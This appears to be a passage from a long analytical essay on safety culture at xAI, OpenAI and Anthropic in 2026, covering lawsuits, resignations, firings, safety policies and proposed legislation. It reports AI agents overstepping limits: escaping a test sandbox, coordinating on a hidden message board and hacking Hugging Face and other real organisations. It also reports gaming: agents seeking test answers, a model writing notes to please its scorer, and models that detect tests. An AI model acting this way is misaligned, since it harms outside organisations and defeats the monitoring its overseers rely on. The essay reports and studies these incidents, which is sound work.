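This case somewhat weakens the claim that intent matters little. On the public evidence, xAI did not want people hurt, and indifference describes most of its conduct. But its staff foresaw the harm, which followed from the owner's preference for a chatbot that refuses very little. Teaching engineers better social judgement would not have changed that preference.

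### New owners and new lawsuits

SpaceX acquired xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, in February 2026. Two co-founders left within 24 hours that month, leaving only half of the original group (CNN, 2026). Former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that to Musk safety meant censorship (relayed by Futurism). Another said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" (The Decoder). All of them spoke after leaving, and some also complained that xAI was merely catching up with its rivals, so frustration may have biased their accounts.

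Musk answered that "Everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Nearly all staff at the nuclear plants said much the same, however well or badly their site performed. xAI did advertise new safety jobs after the scandal. Later in 2026, its coding tool turned out to be able to upload a user's entire directory to the company's servers, which for one person included passwords and private photographs. Willison reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that xAI disabled the feature after an outcry and that Musk promised to delete the data.

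Regulators moved faster than they had over Meta's chatbots. In early January, India ordered a review of Grok and Malaysia opened an investigation. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general also began investigations that month, and the European Commission opened a formal one on 26 January. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). They allege that the companies put growth before safety and misled users about their safeguards. Oregon also claims that more than 90% of xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation initially lacked details that investigators needed, such as a location (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*). If that is true, it suggests that xAI gave little thought to the people who had to use its reports.

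X's safety account replied that people who used Grok this way had "deliberately" broken its terms, and that the company keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics (Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). On 1 December New Mexico, which had already won a verdict against Meta, sued Musk personally along with his companies, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). If internal messages are disclosed in the case, they could show how Musk replied when employees brought him their concerns.

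## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the dispute over trial and error

A company can also do harm with a system it never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype OpenAI did not plan to release.

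OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the company did not report this to the government until September. By early October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its systems, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. The company said that a notice did not mean the agents had seen anything private.

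OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, then shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team, argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that failures like these result from how the company works.

### What staff saw before the attack

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a piece of shared software as a message board, even though the agents were supposed to be working separately. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.

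On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared software, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

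In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board in early July. But the responders on 27 June and the team in May had known about it. Kovarik had described this kind of divided information, and it mattered more here than the OpenAI employee who replied to him had expected.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, where they found stolen credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so, and realised that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental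 attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after making the connection. But it took about eight weeks from the first sighting in May for anyone to understand what the agents were doing, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented this. It reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Testers had a good reason to switch off some other safeguards, because they wanted to know what the models could do at full strength. That reason didn't apply to monitoring, which matters most when models are tested on hacking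 with the safeguards off.

The test's design also made misbehavior more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Including them was defensible, because very hard tasks are useful for measuring the next model. But earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways their developers had not intended, and agents rarely gave up.

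OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer, at least for 27 June. In late May a stray message might have looked like a curiosity, but a month later the responders could see agents cooperating and moving through the network. Hindsight makes any such decision look worse, and nothing published suggests that the people on call were indifferent. They may have seen so many models misbehave in tests that one more case looked normal.

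### Six days and a narrow question

Outsiders know a lot about how the agents behaved but very little about the people involved. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200.

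Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week excludes the sighting in May, the alert on 27 June and the response on 5 July, and so nearly every moment when a person could have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Neither investigation was designed to examine staffing or deadlines. Someone on call may have let the test continue because the team was short of people, because colleagues were waiting for the results, or because nobody had told them they could stop it, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

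A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The comparison is apt because that board traced the Uber crash in Tempe beyond the driver to the company's safety culture. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

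OpenAI did change one rule directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. The company now expects responders to pause the activity if they get one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The burden of proof, which apparently used to fall on whoever wanted to stop a test, now falls on whoever wants to continue it. NASA's principles likewise put the burden on those who wanted to launch a shuttle, but its managers reversed it anyway. OpenAI's rule will therefore be most useful if staff see a colleague halt an expensive run over a false alarm without suffering for it.

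### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

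OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). On 29 September, OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price.

These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money, and they count against the idea that it never slows down. But both pauses came after an escape. The cancelled launch is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on what it had found before customers had the model. However, it also had a commercial reason to cancel, since few companies would pay for an agent that ignores their instructions, and it had another model ready to launch. Meta's delay of Muse is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it was both cautious and in Meta's interest.

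### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, is partly a criticism of a system he helped build. His role gave him an unusually good view of how the company weighed danger before a launch, but it may also have made it easier for him to blame the culture than the reports he oversaw.

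He thinks OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting larger as the systems get more capable. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", and he does not accuse anyone of malice. He objects that the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking the care it needs to.

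The claim about periodic failures proves little by itself, because any imperfect method will sometimes fail. His point about their size matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning from each year's mistakes halves the chance of a serious failure, while greater capability makes the typical failure ten times as harmful. The expected harm then rises fivefold every year, even though the company is learning and can honestly report fewer failures. If the typical failure became only twice as harmful each year, the expected harm would stay level. Whether trial and error still makes sense therefore depends on whether safeguards reduce the chance of failure faster than the harm from each failure grows, and OpenAI has no good way to measure that growth.

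The attack on Hugging Face is in one respect an odd example for him, because iterative deployment is a policy about releases and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. But the way OpenAI ran its research does fit his description. Staff built a test environment, found that agents had got out of bounds, fixed the gaps they knew about and resumed the tests two days later. The habit of releasing first and repairing afterwards seems to have spread to the company's research, where a mistake could hurt outsiders before anyone had to decide on a release.

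Robinson demanded that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that they not build much more capable systems until new science shows how to make those systems choose safely when nobody is watching. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to a Bloomberg extract in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

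As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation or nuclear safety. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so he could easily have missed a few such experts. But he was the person drafting the company's safety framework, so if any worked there, it is remarkable that nobody introduced them to him.

His remark that Silicon Valley lacks wisdom in caring for people is part of the same argument. He thinks humility is needed now, and that it does not come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence" (Tom's Hardware). As Schein's account of assumptions would predict, people who have repeatedly succeeded by moving fast may hear any objection to speed as timidity.

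The industries Robinson admires also learned by trial and error, through accidents that killed thousands of people. He could answer that AI companies can borrow the lessons without repeating the accidents, and this is persuasive for the events of June and July. An engineer from a nuclear plant would not need to understand language models to ask why there was no rule about when to stop the test after an alert. Such experts would be much less help with alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. Robinson accepts this, and said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it.

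He also thought he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this almost impossible at the company's pace. His departure is understandable, but it leaves OpenAI with one fewer person who thinks as he does.

### The replies

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (The Indian Express). Events in August and September showed that it does sometimes pause. But the July attack is hard to reconcile with the claim about capability, since the model involved was plainly more capable than OpenAI could manage in that environment.

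People who had worked with Robinson took him more seriously than OpenAI did in its official statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their replies in his newsletter, thezvi. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique correct and agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, and said he had not arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction. But Achiam argued that the trouble was recent, and that practices which worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient for the new models. Robinson concedes something similar in his essay. This is a comfortable position for anyone who worked on the earlier launches, and the flattering update of April 2025 suggests that the old practices had problems too.

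Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". If AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, roon argued, the company will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment. The argument has some merit, because nobody knew in 2022 how millions of people would use a chatbot, and releasing one was probably the only way to find out. But it is a weak defence of continuing, because roon doesn't say what result would count against the method. A year without incident could be taken as evidence that the method is safe, and a disaster as something the company learned from using it. Roon also assumes that the company and everyone else would survive a disaster in good enough shape to use what they learned.

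Roon was answering Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and now said he regretted helping to spread the idea. Brundage still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up releases but not learning. He added that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

Brundage's distinction is the most useful contribution to the dispute because it can be applied to particular decisions. The tester's memo about eating disorders is a simple case. A company that releases the chatbot after reading her memo will learn from the public what she had already told it, and teenagers will be harmed in the process. The April 2025 update is less clear, because the testers' unease was vague and OpenAI might reasonably have wanted more evidence. On 27 June the responders knew that agents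 were using the message board but not how far they would go, so letting the test run was partly ignorance and partly tolerance of a known fault. A company could also use the distinction before a launch, by asking its staff to write down what they expect to learn by releasing immediately that they could not learn by waiting a month.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make a broader argument for releasing powerful systems widely. They have written that the future will be safer if many people hold power, because more of the world can then help build defences. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). This is a serious reason not to keep powerful models inside a few companies, and it would still hold if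 OpenAI's culture were excellent. But it does not justify a poorly monitored test that gave the public neither a model to use nor a chance to prepare.

Mowshowitz agreed that the culture was broken but thought Robinson's remedy would also fall short. He thought AI companies had needed it six months earlier, and that no amount of ordinary safety engineering would be enough for systems far more intelligent than people. He also denied that the need was new, because a company should prepare for the systems it is about to build. Their views may be closer than Mowshowitz suggests, since Robinson wants the science of alignment to come before much more capable models. They disagree mainly about how bad things could get, and the incidents of 2026 do not resolve that disagreement.

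### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October, two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the company accused them of, among other things, passing material to an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation.

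He said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes they lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

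OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with the three researchers raising concerns. They praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps such matters private.

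Both sides have an obvious interest in their version, and the evidence that would decide between them is not public. OpenAI does need rules about confidential information, especially if it is building models that can hack. It also evidently tolerated the researchers' public comments, which slightly favours its side. They had been posting about the dangers of AI for weeks, and in September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. But giving an outside investigator details the company would rather keep private is different from criticising it on social media, and may do more to prevent an accident.

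Even if OpenAI was right, its silence about the details does harm. An employee whose job includes talking to outside evaluators cannot tell from the published statements which conversation would end her career, so it is safer for her to say less. The company could publish the rules for such conversations, with examples of what staff may share, which would reduce the harm without identifying anyone's offence.

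### A lawsuit, new inspectors and a call for limits

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

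That reply is partly persuasive. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release, so a failing unique to OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. But the other incidents do not explain why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June after seeing the message board in May. Messages from those weeks would help explain that decision, and by late August other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents.

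The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators may get source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers, depending on what each assessment needs (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is a great improvement on six days and one week's events. OpenAI linked the assessments to commitments it had made in a White House accord in September, so they were not purely voluntary. They concern models and safeguards, and an evaluator who sees only those could still miss that the person on call is overworked.

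Two days later OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Robinson had cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, which showed the need for such a system. The company also said it was introducing safety cases that require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepted that they would slow its releases.

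On 30 November Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety improves. OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and said it would rather give up superintelligent AI than lose control of it (РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). This comes close to Robinson's second demand. But the proposal would also bind OpenAI's rivals, partly so that careful companies do not lose business. It leaves open how long OpenAI would wait if its rivals refused.

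Proof may also be hard to get. On 3 December OpenAI wrote that a model which passes its safety tests may still behave differently in unfamiliar situations after launch, and that more capable models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour (РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*). It therefore runs fixed tests but also monitors models in real use and has other AI agents look for faults. Robinson had made much the same point about tests in October, but he took it as a reason to hold back more capable models until the science improves.

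## Anthropic, a company founded on safety concerns

If a company's culture decides how it releases AI, Anthropic should stand out. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough, and they staffed it with people who worried about AI. Anthropic needs the same customers, chips and engineers as OpenAI, so a clear difference in conduct would be good evidence that culture matters. Anthropic does treat its own failures differently, but it is much harder to find a difference in how fast it builds.

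### Founders, recruits and trustees

Several former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said that the founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not get along. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* also mentions quarrels over power and credit. The founders may have been sincere about safety and still have wanted to beat their old employer. Mint reports that people inside Anthropic say its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so a reputation for caution is also worth money to it.

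Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. According to To Vima, the Amodeis once shared a house with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted the movement.

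People who join a company founded on safety concerns might be expected to fear AI but trust their employer, and Zvi Mowshowitz has met both attitudes at Anthropic. He writes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic's technical staff show a much greater sense of responsibility than people at other AI companies. But he has also found that some there believe the company will "muddle through" because it is better run than its rivals. This is only one blogger's impression from conversations.

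Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members can appoint and remove directors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) described a plan for these members to be outside experts who would gain little from the company's success.

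The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* says a special class of stock gives the founders 50.1% of the votes, and it puts each founder's wealth at about $20 billion. Nobody knows whether the Trust would overrule them, or what would happen if it did. What happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023 suggests that formal power may not be enough.

The Trust also has little to do with ordinary releases. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust are told of the decision afterwards. They must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

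The rules for staff are better than those at OpenAI or Google. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can report to someone other than the responsible officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. The tester who wrote the memo about eating disorders could take it to a newspaper without losing her shares for criticising the company, though she might still get in trouble for sharing confidential documents. She might find it harder to question the company's purpose. Former employees told NDTV's columnist that colleagues made it difficult to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity.

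### Holding back, and owning up

Anthropic has restricted access to models since the beginning. At first, only users it had approved could try its chatbot, Claude, and the public didn't get access until the second version in July 2023. In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview months before Google restricted Argon.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes less visible restraint. In February staff noticed that Mythos Preview, while still in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whatever scored its work instead of doing the work, so they discarded three days of training and changed the exercises that had taught it to do this. In April the company froze all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found faults in more than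 10% of the exercises. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

These decisions are better evidence of culture than a pause after a scandal, because Anthropic made them before it knew that its models had attacked anyone. They took up engineers' time and probably reduced revenue. But the account comes from Anthropic itself, which wrote it a month after an embarrassing disclosure and had commercial reasons to protect its models from theft. Anthropic also admits in the post that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms, which suggests that even people who worry about safety can get used to warnings.

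Anthropic also publishes things that make it look bad. In a risk report of 14 August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". More seriously, the report revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company had not been running its biological weapons filters on conversations with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than strangers, but in February 2026, while the filters were still off for them, Anthropic was citing those safeguards as one of its policy's successes.

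### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list on its own.

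Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

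This leaves out the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and less careful. A promise to pause matters most then, because Anthropic would lose something by pausing. That situation may also arise soon. The Los Angeles Times reports that evaluators at METR found Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The policy uses a different measure, but the finding suggests that a "highly capable" model is close.

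Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post that day: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It could have formally kept the promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for changing the text openly.

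But Anthropic also wrote that its models had "clearly approached" some of its thresholds, and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher ones. Changing a threshold at that point does the most to weaken it as a check on drift. NASA's engineers also had reasons for each change, but Anthropic published both versions of its policy, so outsiders can see how far the standard has moved. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

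Anthropic justified the change by citing competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. Anthropic's leaders say they fear the same catastrophe as the employees in Kovarik's story, but they have still reserved the right to go ahead. On this decision at least, their fear of AI made less difference than one would have hoped.

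### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. An outside firm had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while telling the models there was no internet access. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

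Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Dario Amodei in August with questions and was unhappy with the answers. In his second letter, Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face. Casar also complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not said whether there were other incidents.

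In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The company found it only after it began collecting records for METR in August, around seven months later. Staff then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also released the full record of the incident that worried it most, which was part of what Casar had asked for.

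In the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had said that these were mainly operational failures and that its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious. The newer models it tested did better, but still behaved this way at rates it called concerning.

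This is honest error more than indifference, and much of it is the same error OpenAI made. Both companies had monitored their own agents' work but left a gap around hacking tests. Anthropic acknowledged this in its post of 31 August, writing that the thing its security drive had missed "was evaluations". Google had the same trouble with tests run by the security firm Irregular, which Casar's letter also links to Anthropic's tests. Since companies with such different staff made similar mistakes in the same months, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a supplier, a way of testing or ignorance of what the models would do.

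The companies differed more in how they responded. Anthropic disclosed its incidents a week after it began looking for them, while Google confirmed its own break-ins only after the press had reported them. Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside hacking tests on unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information, whereas OpenAI's investigators had only six days on site. Even so, Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after a rival had admitted to some, and we cannot know how long it would otherwise have waited.

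### A brake that would be hard to pull

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft AI safety law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could order a halt.

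Wiblin had other objections to the leaked text. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. Any order to stop would expire after 45 days, after which the government would have to prove its case again. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, and a badly drafted clause also seemed intended to stop them from halting a dangerous model. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

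Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that the damage threshold came from existing California law. He pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a model internally, which matters after Hugging Face. He also said the company would revise the sections on state law, and agreed that the bar for halting a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

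Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government needs to be able to stop a model before arguing about it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The draft is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier positions. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was lobbying against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In June 2026 it still wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic could say that the draft met that condition, but the company's critics think a law so difficult to use falls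 well short of it.

Anthropic had a respectable motive for wanting a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June, and Wiblin accepts that some officials would abuse a power to halt models. But he suggests a simple remedy, letting state attorneys general go to the same court. A company that feared only a hostile White House should have little trouble accepting this. If Anthropic rejects it, the more likely reason is that it doesn't want anyone to stop it. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he blamed poor communication.

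### Two resignations and a stock market listing

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that the organisation faced constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* takes this to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. He may have meant that, and the company dropped its promise to pause only fifteen days later. But he described the same difficulty in himself and in society, and the published lines don't mention the policy.

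Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned as a researcher in September. He wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and warned that some people who build AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He considered Anthropic reckless for continuing to develop more advanced AI at all, so better procedures would not have satisfied him. Amodei answered with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and some of his senior colleagues had already signed a letter asking for coordination on the pace of development. Amodei has also said that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

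Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, but later fell closer to $1 trillion. More than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco offices, including Coxon, demanded a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself.

By then the company had more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment, puts the staff at 5,300 and says that nearly all of them are now millionaires, though it finds little euphoria among them. Still, OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how a share sale can make a sudden stop unwelcome, and Anthropic's employees could now lose a great deal from one.

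Several prominent people in AI safety who had once counted Anthropic as an ally broke with it before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps run a firm that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed", but did not say how many. A company could also fit that description just by being ahead, since whoever builds the most powerful system first has the first chance to lose control of it. Being ahead is part of Anthropic's plan, so this explanation offers little reassurance.

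### Does a careful leader improve the others?

Anthropic's spokesperson answered Nolan's questions with the argument the company has always used. Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that rivals start to compete on safety. To have this influence, it has to build models as good as theirs. Nobody would copy the safety practices of a company two years behind, and such a company would have less to study, since many problems appear only in the most advanced models.

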